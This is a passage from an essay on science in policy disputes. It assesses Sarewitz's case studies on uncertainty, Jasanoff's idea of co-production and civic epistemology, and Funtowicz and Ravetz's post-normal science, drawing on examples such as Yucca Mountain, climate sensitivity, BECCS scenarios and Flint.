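Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, described the earthquake as the best recorded in the world up to then. Yet it did not fit simple models of when earthquakes recur, and the instruments picked up no clear warning signs. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. Bakun had made the original forecast with one co-author.

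The Parkfield forecasters were overconfident, as Sarewitz said, but it is only a guess that the low stakes made them so. Earthquakes at Parkfield had looked unusually regular, which is an ordinary reason for confidence. There was also no political fight there, so the case provides no evidence about political disputes.

There was certainly one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. Water can corrode the containers and carry the waste away, so the department needed to know how fast it seeped through the rock. Sarewitz reports these estimates, in millimetres a year:

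| Period | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Field studies | 4 to 10 |
| Until the mid-1990s | Models, laboratory work and expert judgement | 0.1 to 1 |
| After the department dug a tunnel | Seven outside experts (95 per cent range) | 1 to 30 |

With the middle figures, the site was dry enough to meet federal safety standards. Outside reviewers and critics then pushed the department to dig a tunnel and sample the rock directly. Rock from 300 metres down contained traces of radioactive material from Cold War bomb tests, so some water had travelled that far in less than 50 years. Attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results. Sarewitz concluded that after 20 years of research the uncertainty seemed only to have increased.

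The stated uncertainty increased, but that may have been progress. The first field estimate lies inside the final range, while the estimates made in between, which were stated with confidence, barely overlap it. Those intermediate estimates came from laboratories working for the agency that wanted the site to open. A minister who funded the tunnel to narrow the range would have been disappointed but better informed about the risk.

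The case also suggests that outside scrutiny matters more than the stakes. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain as the only candidate site in 1987, against Nevada's wishes, but the estimates stayed low and narrow for years afterwards. They changed when people outside the department could demand that they be checked.

Political decisions determined what happened next. In 2002 President Bush approved the site, although uncertainty about it had grown. Sarewitz attributes the approval to Republican control of the government. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped the funding. The nuclear regulator's staff later found that the design broadly met the safety requirements. Claim 3 is hard to find in this history.

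Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, is the most important of Sarewitz's cases. A US panel estimated it in 1979 at 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC was still using that range in 2001, although the models had improved enormously. Van der Sluijs and three colleagues argued in 1998 that modellers kept the range steady through judgement and negotiation, because a change could have had political consequences. Outside the IPCC, estimates varied. Interviews with 16 experts gave an average of 2.6°C, and a study based on temperatures over the past century gave a 90 per cent range of 1.0 to 9.3°C. Sarewitz took this as another sign that involving more scientists and institutions makes estimates of uncertainty unstable.

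In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Researchers narrowed the range by combining studies of clouds and other processes, the record of modern warming, and evidence from ancient climates, not by relying on the newest models, whose estimates ran from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. They combined the geological and atmospheric views that Sarewitz had doubted anyone could put together, while the politics was as heated as ever. Of all the later results, this one is the strongest evidence against his third step.

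It weakens his conclusion less. Halving the width of the range took 42 years, and as with parties A and B, the narrower range affects a decision only if it moves somebody across a threshold.

The case also reveals a tension in Sarewitz's argument. He says that political controversy increases uncertainty, yet he accepts an explanation in which it stopped scientists from changing their range. In a footnote he mentions Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne's suggestion that scientists are freer to express uncertainty when policy does not depend on their work. Both effects could be real, because a body that speaks for a whole field has reasons to keep its figures steady and outsiders have reasons to question them.

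Sarewitz saw some of this himself on a National Research Council panel on climate between 2001 and 2003. A draft of the panel's report warned that further research might not soon reduce uncertainty. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the council would not publish the report unless that language was removed. The final version did not discuss uncertainty, and its title no longer included the word. This is Sarewitz's own account, but he quotes the drafts and memos.

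### Settling the values first

Sarewitz thinks people often argue about science because it is safer than arguing about what they want. A politician can defer to an expert and never say who should bear the burden of a policy. He calls such disputes "scientized", and his clearest example is genetically modified food. In many European countries, most people surveyed said they would not buy it even if it were safe, good for the environment and cheaper. They distrusted the companies and worried about farming, landscape and globalisation. But World Trade Organization rules allowed governments to restrict such food only on scientific grounds, so governments had to present these worries as claims about risk.

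Sarewitz therefore proposed reversing the linear model, so that disputes about values would no longer be argued as disputes about science. Politicians would first debate values openly and agree on some goals. Scientists would then help to pursue those goals and check whether the policies worked. The American response to acid rain eventually followed roughly this order. A ten-year research programme costing about $600 million produced excellent science but no agreed view of the problem. In 1990 Congress adopted tradable permits for sulphur emissions, partly because they calmed lawmakers from coal-burning states, and researchers could then monitor the effects.

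Sarewitz suggested a "quiet period" for gridlocked disputes, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum would also have to state the values and private interests behind it.

Sarewitz argued that scientific disciplines are full of values, but he also wanted to set the science aside so that people could discuss values by themselves. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, objected that setting the science aside restores the boundary between facts and values on which the linear model depends. They thought scientists, their audiences and scholars of science studies should instead talk openly about the assumptions and limits of scientific advice.

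In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) replied that most natural scientists have neither the time nor the incentive to learn science studies, and might not like it if they did. Scholars in that field had long ago rejected the hope that the public would make better decisions if it understood science better, so Sarewitz and Pielke saw no reason to expect more from teaching scientists about science studies. They said political disputes end when one side gains enough power to impose its view, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to the conflict, as happened when A paid B in the invented example.

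The reply answers the remedy well but does not answer the objection. Sarewitz could have defended himself better, since his rule allows scientists to take part and requires them to mix facts with values in public. Lövbrand and Öberg are still right to the extent that the proposal keeps the two stages of the linear model and reverses their order.

Reversing the order causes trouble when people need science to learn what they have at stake. Nobody could fight over refrigerants and the ozone layer until chemists suggested that refrigerants might destroy it. Sarewitz concedes that some disputes, including the one over climate, exist only because of research, but says that discovering a problem is different from resolving the dispute about it. That is true, but people also need to know how big the problem is. Someone with a house by the beach may not care about a sea-level rise of ten centimetres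 but care a great deal about a rise of one metre. A and B could not tell whether they disagreed until they had some idea of the probability of harm.

The proposal is therefore better suited to a dispute like the European one over genetically modified food, where people already knew what they wanted, than to one over a newly discovered pollutant. It would also help anyone who gains from delay. Sarewitz expected that politicians who could no longer wait for the next round of research would have to defend inaction by appealing to their own values, but they might instead wait for the quiet period to end.

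### Selection and cherry-picking

Sarewitz writes that when causes are complicated, "all uses of facts are selective". In a note he says he does not mean to excuse deliberate manipulation or deny that some research is bad, but he thinks removing both would hardly affect the disputes he describes. He offers no test for telling legitimate selection from cherry-picking, so a company that pays to create doubt about whether its product is harmful could describe its conduct in his terms.

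Sarewitz's own cases suggest a way to tell whether people who choose different facts are expressing their values or misrepresenting the evidence. The oceanographers and the biologists chose facts that answered different questions, one about the temperature of the sea and the other about the safety of whales. Such a choice shows what people care about, which more research may not change. But someone who kept citing the uncorrected satellite record after 2006 was giving only the convenient answer to a single question and leaving out the correction. Other scientists can show that this misrepresents the evidence.

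Hazard researchers who blame rising storm losses on coastal building are not contradicting climatologists who think that storms are getting stronger. But a senator who cites only the hazard research when asked about the strength of storms is cherry-picking, even if every fact is true. Sarewitz's argument needs a distinction between these cases, because otherwise the excess of objectivity would include anything anyone chose to cite. With this distinction, the argument applies mainly to disputes about which question matters, and much less to disputes like the one over the satellites, where both sides were asking the same question.

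## Jasanoff's account of how science and social order are made together

Sarewitz wanted people to settle their values first and bring in the science afterwards. Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches science studies at Harvard, doubts that either can come first. She argues that people work out what the world contains while working out how to run it, and that each activity shapes the other. She calls this *co-production*, which she defines in *States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2004) as the proposition that our ways of knowing and representing the world "are inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it".

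One of her examples, taken from the historian William Storey, concerns sugar cane in Mauritius, then a British colony. In the 1930s small farmers there grew a variety called Uba. It produced a heavy crop but less sugar than the canes on the big estates, and since the factories paid by weight, Uba suited the farmers better than the factory owners. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for it. The farmers rioted, and the economy came to a standstill. The British government then ended the political dispute by giving the farmers new hybrid canes with high yields.

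Jasanoff rejects two simpler accounts of such cases: that scientists discover how nature works and society adjusts, and that powerful interests decide what scientists find. She is wary of the phrase "social construction" because it suggests that society comes first. The factory owners could set a price for Uba, but they could not decide how much sugar it contained, and the sugar content did not determine who should bear the loss.

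The Mauritian case shows that science and politics influence each other, which is a weaker claim than that they are "inseparable". A defender of claim 1 (that scientists can establish facts apart from values) can accept this and still expect a chemist to measure sugar honestly. The stronger claim is that some of the things scientists measure only make sense given certain political choices. This is hard to believe about sugar, but more plausible about a country's "contribution to global warming".

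### Four routes

Jasanoff says co-production usually happens through the making of identities, institutions, discourses and representations. Studies in her book illustrate each of the four, and most studies involve more than one.

- *Identities* are people's ideas of who they are. French patients with muscular dystrophy made a genetic disease part of their identity and formed an association. They then helped to decide how researchers studied the disease, which specialists had usually decided alone.
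- *Institutions* include agencies, laboratories and courts. In 1898 Britain founded an Imperial Department of Agriculture for the West Indies to deal with a crisis in its sugar colonies. The department gave scientists a role in government and let officials treat social problems as natural ones. Other territories copied it.
- *Discourses* are ways of talking that make some positions easier to state than others. African governments had to negotiate at first in a language that called elephants "endangered". Over several rounds of talks they won acceptance for the idea that people could both hunt and protect elephants, and the animal became "manageable".
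- *Representations* are pictures, maps and models. Climate once meant the sum of many places' weather. Satellites and computer models helped scientists to represent it as a single global system, which gave governments a reason to create global bodies to study and manage it.

People now often use "co-production" in a different sense, for research that scientists do jointly with those who will use the results, such as a study of a falling water table that hydrologists and farmers design together. In a 2014 interview, Future Earth's *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, Jasanoff jokingly called this "Miramax co-production", after film credits. Joint research is optional, but she thinks co-production in her sense happens "like it or not", even in a closed panel of physicists that never consults the people affected by its work.

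### Whose emissions?

Jasanoff's favourite climate example began in 1990, when the World Resources Institute (WRI), an American research organisation working with UN agencies, estimated how much each country was contributing to global warming. It ranked Brazil, China and India among the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, replied in *Global warming in an unequal world* (1991), where they described the idea that developing countries must share the blame as "environmental colonialism". In a summary of the argument, also titled *Global warming in an unequal world* (1990), the Centre described the WRI's figures as "mathematical jugglery".

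The dispute was partly about how to calculate what each country adds to the air. Oceans and forests absorb much of what people emit, so the calculation has to divide that absorption among countries. The WRI divided it in proportion to emissions, so a country that emitted more received a larger share. Agarwal and Narain thought that everyone on Earth had an equal right to it. A hypothetical example with two countries shows how much this matters. Together they emit 120 units, and nature absorbs 60.

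| | Rich country (100 million people) | Poor country (300 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 | 40 |
| Left over, if absorption follows emissions | 40 | 20 |
| Left over, if absorption follows population | 65 | −5 |

By the WRI's method, the poor country causes a third of the problem. By the other method, it causes none and has 5 units to spare. Both calculations use the same measurements and give the same total left in the air, 60 units.

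According to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, Agarwal and Narain also objected that the WRI ignored past emissions, gave too much weight to rice and livestock, and failed to distinguish the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. Jasanoff calls the emissions of the poor "subsistence emissions" and contrasts a subsistence farmer's rice paddy with the third car in a rich family's garage. She says the prevailing view treated all carbon alike and so reproduced an existing inequality. She calls Agarwal and Narain "naive co-productionists" because they attached a moral word to a physical one.

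The case damages claim 1, but less than she suggests. Jasanoff says that Agarwal and Narain were in effect calling emissions from overconsumption "more dangerous". That is wrong as physics, since a tonne of methane warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but their point was about fairness. Part of the dispute was also an ordinary scientific question about how much methane Indian paddies emit. When Indian scientists measured methane from paddies across the country in 1991, they estimated about 4 million tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of an earlier American figure.

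A defender of the linear model could therefore tell scientists to measure gross emissions and leave politicians to argue about justice. The philosopher Henry Shue separated the questions this way in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), asking who should pay to prevent warming, who should pay to cope with it, what distribution of wealth would make the bargaining fair, and how to share out emissions over the long term. But the WRI had presented its answer to a question about fairness as a measurement, and readers could not have corrected for this without knowing how it had divided the absorption.

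Jasanoff also says that Agarwal and Narain implied that carbon markets would fracture on ethical grounds, and that this had since happened. This reading is strange, because Agarwal and Narain proposed a global system of tradeable permits. With equal shares per person, the poor country in the example could sell its 5 spare units. Some of the problems in carbon markets have also had simpler causes, such as European governments issuing too many permits.

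### Carbon removal in the scenarios

The IPCC's treatment of carbon removal is a better test of co-production because modellers made a technical choice and then had to deal with its political effects. Researchers use integrated assessment models to explore how the world might limit warming. These models combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate. A modeller typically sets a goal, and the computer searches for the cheapest way to reach it.

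Beck and Mahony, in *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* (2018), describe a change in how these scenarios were made. The IPCC had produced an earlier set itself, published in 2000, starting with stories about how societies might develop. For its fifth assessment, in 2013 and 2014, it asked outside modellers to write new ones so that it would continue to assess knowledge rather than produce it. The modellers started with a physical quantity, the extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, and worked out ways of reaching it.

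The lowest scenario, RCP2.6, gave a good chance of staying below 2°C. Modellers reached it by relying heavily on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which involves growing plants that take carbon dioxide from the air, then burning them for energy and capturing and burying the carbon dioxide released. Nobody was doing this on nearly the scale assumed, but in the models it allowed the world to "overshoot" by emitting too much for several decades and then removing the excess.

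The IPCC also reclassified the technology. Its third assessment treated carbon capture and storage as geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The fourth treated it as mitigation, and the fifth did the same with BECCS. Beck and Mahony argue that this made a speculative technology look like a normal policy option and perhaps gave it priority over faster emission cuts. Modellers had mainly considered cost and technical feasibility, even though growing enough plants could displace people and threaten food supplies, and overshoot leaves much of the work to later generations.

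Beck and Mahony find it ironic that the IPCC, which had moved away from social forecasting to protect its neutrality, ended up with more speculative and politically loaded futures than before. They doubt that BECCS would have passed the older test of social plausibility. The separation between writing scenarios and assessing them was also weak in practice. CIPS reports that the 2014 volume on mitigation had about 270 authors, 20 to 30 of whom collaborated closely with one another, mostly on large modelling exercises.

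In the modellers' defence, a scenario is a conditional statement of the kind Betz recommended: *if* BECCS works at this scale, the world can emit this much and stay below 2°C. Modellers included the low scenario to keep as many options open as possible, and leaving it out would also have been a political choice. But people could repeat the conclusion without the condition, as with the 2007 sea-level figures. Someone also had to choose which conditions to model, and could have chosen a different one, such as much lower energy use.

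It is harder to show that the scenarios changed what governments did. If modellers had reported that 2°C was out of reach without BECCS, governments might have cut emissions faster, or they might have given up on 2°C. Beck and Mahony show that the scenarios made overshoot easier to discuss, which is a smaller effect. The choice to include BECCS was also not permanent. In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on 1.5°C that included a pathway without it, based on lower energy demand and new forests.

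### How countries decide what counts as proof

If science and social order develop together, countries with different political habits should test the same claims differently. Jasanoff calls a society's way of testing claims its *civic epistemology*. In *Sheila Jasanoff*, Jasanoff and Joly (2019) define it as the formal and informal rules by which a society handles public proof, including how it produces and tests knowledge, chooses experts and expects officials to reason.

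Jasanoff developed the idea by comparing countries. In *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), she and two colleagues compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated toxic substances. Regulators read much the same studies, but the Americans published detailed risk estimates and defended them in court, while the Europeans relied more on private negotiation among officials, experts and industry.

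Formaldehyde is an example. Around 1980, researchers reported that rats breathing high doses of it developed nasal cancer. Builders were then insulating walls with a foam that gave off formaldehyde. Canada banned the foam in 1980. The United States banned it in 1982, but a year later a court overturned the ban, partly because it thought the rat study was too small to support a precise estimate of human risk. Britain kept the foam in use.

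*Designs on Nature* (2005) extended the comparison to biotechnology. American regulators decided that a genetically modified crop was a product like any other and that the method of making it did not matter much. British officials asked expert committees to consider experiments case by case. Germany held a parliamentary inquiry and passed a special law on genetic engineering. Simplifying a good deal, Jasanoff found these national styles:

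| Country | What makes a claim credible | Who counts as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Numbers and formal reasons that survive a challenge | Someone with professional skills |
| Britain | Evidence that trusted people have weighed together | Someone with experience and a record of public service |
| Germany | Reasoned agreement among recognised institutions | Someone with training who can also speak for an institution |

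These comparisons give reason to doubt that better evidence will make every country's policy converge. For example, a British official's assurance that wise people had examined a chemical would do little to persuade an American court.

Culture is easy to overuse as an explanation, though. British rules allowed the foam in walls with masonry on the inside, which keeps fumes out of rooms better than the timber walls common in North America, so part of the difference may have come from how houses were built. National policies also change faster than cultures are supposed to. David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American regulation was often stricter than European regulation until about 1990, after which the pattern reversed. Jasanoff can fairly reply that she is explaining how countries justify decisions, not how strict they are, but this means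 that civic epistemology cannot predict which country will ban a chemical.

### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, turned from how societies use expertise to how they should use it. She called risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris". Analysts who use them concentrate on what they can measure, hide judgements behind claims of objectivity, and seldom question their starting assumptions. For instance, toxicologists had become very good at testing chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. She wanted to keep these methods but add habits that make assessors admit what they do not know.

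She proposed four subjects for assessors to discuss with the public. Carbon removal, which was not her example, shows what they would involve.

- *Framing*: what is the purpose? Assessors would ask whether the problem is to find the cheapest route to a temperature in 2100, or something else, such as ending the use of fossil fuels.
- *Vulnerability*: who will be hurt? A table of average food prices would not be enough. Jasanoff says people's history, place and social ties affect how well they cope with harm, so assessors would need to hear from those living on the land where the crops would grow.
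- *Distribution*: who benefits? Overshoot helps countries that emit a lot today. Jasanoff wants people to discuss such effects early in research, instead of asking an ethics committee to approve the result.
- *Learning*: how can we know? If the BECCS plants never appear, some people will blame low carbon prices and others will say the idea was always fanciful. Assessors would compare these explanations instead of assuming that the lesson is obvious.

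Jasanoff does not think inviting the public is enough. People may arrive too late or lack the time and knowledge to take part, and openness can make a dispute worse by giving each side more material to attack. She mentions a 1998 American law that required public access to data from publicly funded research. Its sponsor wanted the data behind a study that had helped justify strict limits on air pollution.

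The four questions would have improved the carbon removal scenarios, because the ones about vulnerability and distribution are meant to bring out the objections about land and later generations. But the proposal has no rule for when to stop. There is always another framing to consider, and a company facing regulation could keep asking for one. Jasanoff admitted that her four concepts were untested and might not be enough to change institutions.

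### Does co-production explain anything?

Co-production is open to the complaint that it fits any outcome, since scientists and officials can be described as working out an order together whether they agree or fight. Jasanoff raised a version of this complaint herself, saying that a theory has to offer more than a children's song in which everything hangs together "because it's all one piece". She answered that co-production is an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, rather than a theory with laws and predictions, and that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". She thought it could still improve descriptions, guide action and, to a modest extent, predict.

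That protects the idea from refutation, but examples cannot show that science and social order are inseparable if nothing could count as a case where they are separate. The 2005 correction of a wrong sign in the satellite temperature record looks like such a case, because no identity or institution had to change. A supporter could say that the correction was too minor to count, or that it depended on journals and shared data, but all science depends on such things. Co-production is more informative when someone uses it to make a specific claim, as Beck and Mahony did when they said that a different way of building scenarios would have kept BECCS out.

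Another complaint is that co-production describes without advising. Jasanoff's four questions are advice, but they do not follow from co-production. The WRI's tally and Agarwal and Narain's were both co-produced, so judging which was fairer requires a further principle, such as equal shares per person. Jasanoff's own advice relies on democratic principles that she would have to defend separately. She also hopes the idea will help indirectly, because people who learn to see the choices inside a measurement will start to argue about them, though Agarwal and Narain did so before her book was published.

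The most serious complaint is that co-production gives no way to tell when science is right. In *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, Jasanoff (2022) argues that experts who make facts for policy have to do what politicians do, such as respecting diverse standpoints and combining different opinions. She adds that they must follow their own society's accepted ways of testing knowledge. But she is writing about *credible* facts, and a credible claim can be false. Her dispute with the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans over who counts as an expert raised a similar problem.

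In a recent interview, Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff says that evidence about complex matters can support several readings. She compares this to the photograph of a dress that some people in 2015 saw as black and blue and others as white and gold. The comparison supports her point less well than it seems to, because although what people saw depended on their brains, the dress was black and blue, and anyone could check by going to the shop. Disputes over climate policy are harder partly because there is often no similarly simple way to check.

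Still, Jasanoff does not think every fact needs public debate. She is content to let a small community of physicists decide whether there is good evidence for a new subatomic particle, but people may reasonably want more openness and more say when the subject is infectious disease. She also distinguishes the old entanglement of science with politics from the current worry about it. Patrons used to leave scientists somewhat free to judge what good science was, and the worry now is that political agendas are replacing those judgements. This distinction gives scientists' own standards more authority than critics of co-production might expect.

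Jasanoff offers seven questions to help people decide how far to leave a matter to experts. They cover who set the experts' questions, who claims to be an expert and on what authority, what evidence they use, who oversees or criticises them, how others can object, and how disagreements are settled. These are good questions for someone who cannot check the science. Asking them about the satellite record before 2005 would have shown that rival teams were examining the data, which was a reason to expect that a mistake would be found, but it would not have revealed the wrong sign.

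## Post-normal science and the extended peer community

Jasanoff's seven questions are for people who must rely on others to check the science. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, wanted such people to do some of the checking themselves. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), they argued that this was necessary when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called the work needed on such problems *post-normal science*.

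The "normal" in "post-normal science" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used *normal science* for the routine work researchers do between scientific revolutions. A chemist doing normal science works on puzzles her colleagues consider worth solving, uses methods they accept, and can expect to find an answer. She handles uncertainty by habit and doesn't need to discuss her values. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought people had wrongly taken this as the pattern for dealing with environmental problems. Funtowicz says in a later guide that normal science is still necessary for these problems but no longer sufficient.

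### The diagram

Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a diagram to show which kind of work a problem needs. The horizontal axis is *systems uncertainties*, or how poorly people understand the whole system they are trying to manage. The vertical axis is *decision stakes*, or all the costs, benefits and value commitments that people have in the issue. Two curves around the bottom left corner, where both are low, divide the diagram into three zones.

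| Zone | Main uncertainty | Stakes | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Inexact measurements, which routine methods can handle | Simple and small | Specialists and users of the results |
| Professional consultancy | Unreliable theories or data, which call for personal judgement | A client's purposes, which may be hard to pin down | Clients as well |
| Post-normal science | Near-ignorance, or doubt about what is right | Purposes that conflict | Everyone with a stake |

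Checking whether a factory keeps to its limit for a pollutant in a river is applied science. Technicians take samples by a standard method and calculate an average, and a regulator compares it with the limit.

Working out how a large chemical plant might fail and poison an estuary requires professional consultancy. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought it unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to build the same model of a complex plant, just as nobody expects two architects to design the same house. The engineers also need to know who has the burden of proof, because a plant's treatment depends on whether it is presumed safe or dangerous until proven otherwise.

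Funtowicz and Ravetz's main example of a post-normal problem was rising seas. Every step from emissions to warming to sea level was uncertain, and cities might have to rebuild or move people long before the uncertainty shrank. They thought this reversed the usual roles of hard facts and soft values, because the forecasts were soft and the success of any plan would depend on what people were willing to give up.

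A high value on either axis alone takes a problem out of the inner zones. If the factory's owners refuse to publish their measurements and residents demand to see them, the chemistry is as easy as before, but the stakes now include the residents' right to know. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that such a problem is no longer one of applied science.

This rule is much broader than Funtowicz and Ravetz's well-known phrase, which requires four conditions together, and it covers too many cases. The Parkfield earthquake forecast was very uncertain, yet few people lived nearby and nobody needed them to review the seismology. Funtowicz and Ravetz put pure research in the bottom left corner because scientists generally choose problems they expect to solve, but Parkfield shows that those expectations can be wrong. The diagram makes more sense if it applies only to problems that require a policy decision.

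Funtowicz and Ravetz have few objections to the linear model in the innermost zone. They say that post-normal science complements applied science and does not replace it. But they object to treating sea-level rise as if it were the factory's average.

### From truth to quality

Funtowicz and Ravetz thought that for many policy problems nobody could find out in time whether a scientific claim was true, or even whether experiments supported it. Forecasts often came from computer models whose inputs might be experts' guesses, and modellers might be able to compare the outputs only with those of other untestable models. Ordinary error bars did not help much. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who said that random variation was small compared with other uncertainties in estimates such as the health risks of chemicals.

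Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore proposed to judge information by its quality, which depends on its intended use. Reviewers would look at the product, the process behind it, the people involved and the purpose. They also devised NUSAP, a notation for showing how good a number is. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) went further, writing that in post-normal science, science is "no longer imagined as delivering truth". Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche (2017), in *The Ethos of Post-Normal Science*, likewise say that the goal of post-normal science is quality and not knowledge.

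A report can be true and still be useless for a particular purpose. Suppose a factory reports that the river beside it contained an average of 4 milligrams of a pollutant per litre over a month, which is below the legal limit of an average of 5. The report is true, but the concentration was 2 on 29 days and 62 on the thirtieth. If fish die at 50, the report is useless to anyone trying to protect them. Funtowicz and Ravetz make the same point about averages that conceal damaging peaks.

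Quality therefore adds to the demand for truth rather than replacing it. Anglers who reject the average still want a true answer about whether the fish will die. More recent statements are easier to accept. In *Post-Normal Science*, Kovacic and Funtowicz say that they do not reject truth but want a more modest idea of it, and they deny that respecting several perspectives makes them relativists. In a summary of a 2025 talk by Funtowicz, the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC) contrasts fitness for purpose with "absolute truth" and perfect prediction, two things few scientists claim to offer.

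### Who joins, and who decides

In an *extended peer community*, everyone with a stake in an issue helps judge the science used to decide it. Funtowicz and Ravetz include residents, patients, pressure groups, lawyers and investigative journalists. They expect these people to notice problems early and to know local conditions, as sheep farmers in Cumbria did after Chernobyl. They also value what they call "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official documents. An angler who finds dead fish once a month could alert technicians to a problem that their average doesn't show.

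Lyme disease is one of their examples. In the 1970s, mothers around Lyme, Connecticut, noticed that many local children had swollen joints and pressed doctors to investigate. Specialists then worked out that ticks spread the disease and later identified the bacterium. The mothers raised the question and supplied the first evidence, but did not have to settle the cause.

Another of their examples, complementary medicine, is less reassuring. They suggest that it could be a "type-case" for post-normal science and observe that it keeps growing, which shows that people want it but not that it works. A patient who gets better after taking a remedy cannot tell whether he would have recovered anyway, which is why doctors run blinded trials in which some patients receive no treatment.

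Advocates of an extended peer community are vague about who decides. Some want scientific expertise to be considered alongside local and environmental concerns. Funtowicz says that the affected communities' criteria determine what the problems are and whether the solutions are good. Neither account explains what should happen if a resident and a toxicologist disagree about a measurement.

Funtowicz and Ravetz argue for participation because they think science needs a wider group to work on these problems, rather than by appealing to a general wish for more democracy. Their proposal can therefore be tested by whether participation produces better assessments.

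### A health study in the Serchio Valley

*Research is in the air in Valle del Serchio* (De Marchi, Ficorilli and Biggeri, 2022) describes a health study in Tuscany's Serchio Valley that tried to put the extended peer community into practice. The valley has several sources of pollution, and residents had long worried about one possible source, a copper foundry in the town of Barga. The main worry was that cadmium and other heavy metals were getting into the soil and water. The study ran in eight municipalities from January 2019 to September 2022, according to *Aria di Ricerca in Valle del Serchio*, which covers the research on kidney disease.

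Members of 18 local associations publicised the study and helped organise a survey of what residents knew and thought about their health and environment. The researchers distributed 1,052 questionnaires and got back 915 valid ones, or 87 per cent. They presented the results at a public meeting attended by mayors before the medical part of the research.

*Post-normal science 30 years on* (Kovacic and Biggeri, 2023) reports that residents formed a committee on their own initiative, which made it easier for the researchers and the local administration to talk. Residents also set up out-patient clinics when the Covid-19 pandemic restricted the work. Letting them collect and handle biological samples caused problems because the ethics rules provided only for medical experts. The medical ethics committee did not think that research created jointly with citizens was its responsibility.

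Before the study was over, the participants also discussed how to interpret the possible results and what policies might follow. Residents often suspected that local institutions would distort the findings to support policies they had already chosen. Discussing interpretations in advance would improve almost any study, since it makes it harder for either side to change how they judge the results after seeing them.

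Participation changed how the study ran, but it is less clear that it made the estimates of kidney disease more accurate. A high return rate does not rule out bias, since associations worried about a foundry may find it easiest to reach other worried people. Finding out whether the residents improved the estimates would require comparing them with the results of a conventional study in the same valley.

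Flint, Michigan, provides a comparison of roughly that kind, although nobody there set out to practise post-normal science. In 2014 the city began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it to stop lead pipes from corroding. Officials told residents that the water was safe. In 2015 residents collected hundreds of samples from their own taps, and scientists at Virginia Tech found much more lead in them than the official tests had shown. The city went back to its old supply that October.

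Residents' participation changed the assessment in Flint. Engineers already knew that corrosive water dissolves lead, so the science was not especially uncertain. The case therefore supports the view that high stakes alone can justify a check by outsiders. It also shows how much outsiders may depend on ordinary science, since the residents' water samples were persuasive because a laboratory measured the lead in them by standard methods.

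### Can anyone measure the axes?

The diagram has no units, and people in a dispute may not agree where their problem belongs on it. Kønig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, admit this. David Wojick, commenting on Funtowicz's guide, mentioned New Jersey's debate over sea-level rise, where estimates for 2100 ran from a foot or less to five feet or more. He thought that supporters of a policy tend to say the science is certain enough and opponents that it is not, so they also dispute the degree of uncertainty.

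Funtowicz and Ravetz offered the diagram as an aid to thought, and said it was enough to identify the dominant elements of an issue. Some institutions have used their ideas in this way. *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (Petersen, Cath and colleagues, 2011) reports that the agency introduced guidance on uncertainty in 2003, after a scandal over how it had handled uncertainty, and guidance on participation in 2007.

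Andrea Saltelli, who checked models and indicators for the European Commission, also found post-normal science hard to reduce to a formula or checklist. He had specialised in sensitivity analysis, varying a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. Post-normal science led him to ask who had wanted the model, who had paid for it and whose views its makers had heard. With a model of buried nuclear waste, for instance, he could vary the flow of water through the rock and also ask why the modellers had assumed the waste should be buried. These questions are useful as long as nobody treats a model's source of funding as proof that the model is wrong.

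The diagram may be enough for an analyst who only needs an aid to thought, but it is also a rule for who is entitled to judge the science. If an oil company and a fishing village disagree about which zone their dispute is in, they need some other way to decide who should settle that question.

The axes may also depend on each other. Sarewitz argued that uncertainty grows as the political stakes rise, in which case a problem that moves up the diagram also moves to the right. Funtowicz and Ravetz, who devised the diagram, now treat this as a strength. Kovacic and Funtowicz cite the pair's 2025 article, *Knowledge, Power, and Participation in the Post-Normal Age*, in saying that the interdependence of facts and stakes helps to explain the growing tension between science and society. That is a fair reply to the objection that the axes should be independent. But the interdependence also means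 that a company could push a problem into the post-normal zone by paying people to dispute the evidence, and then claim a place in the peer community.

### Capture and closure

Organised interests can also dominate participation. Kovacic and Biggeri summarise Strumińska-Kutra and Scholl's argument that unequal power within an extended peer community may only make existing arrangements look more democratic. Saltelli shares this worry and mentions ethicists who were isolated in a discussion of artificial intelligence because industry representatives filled the room.

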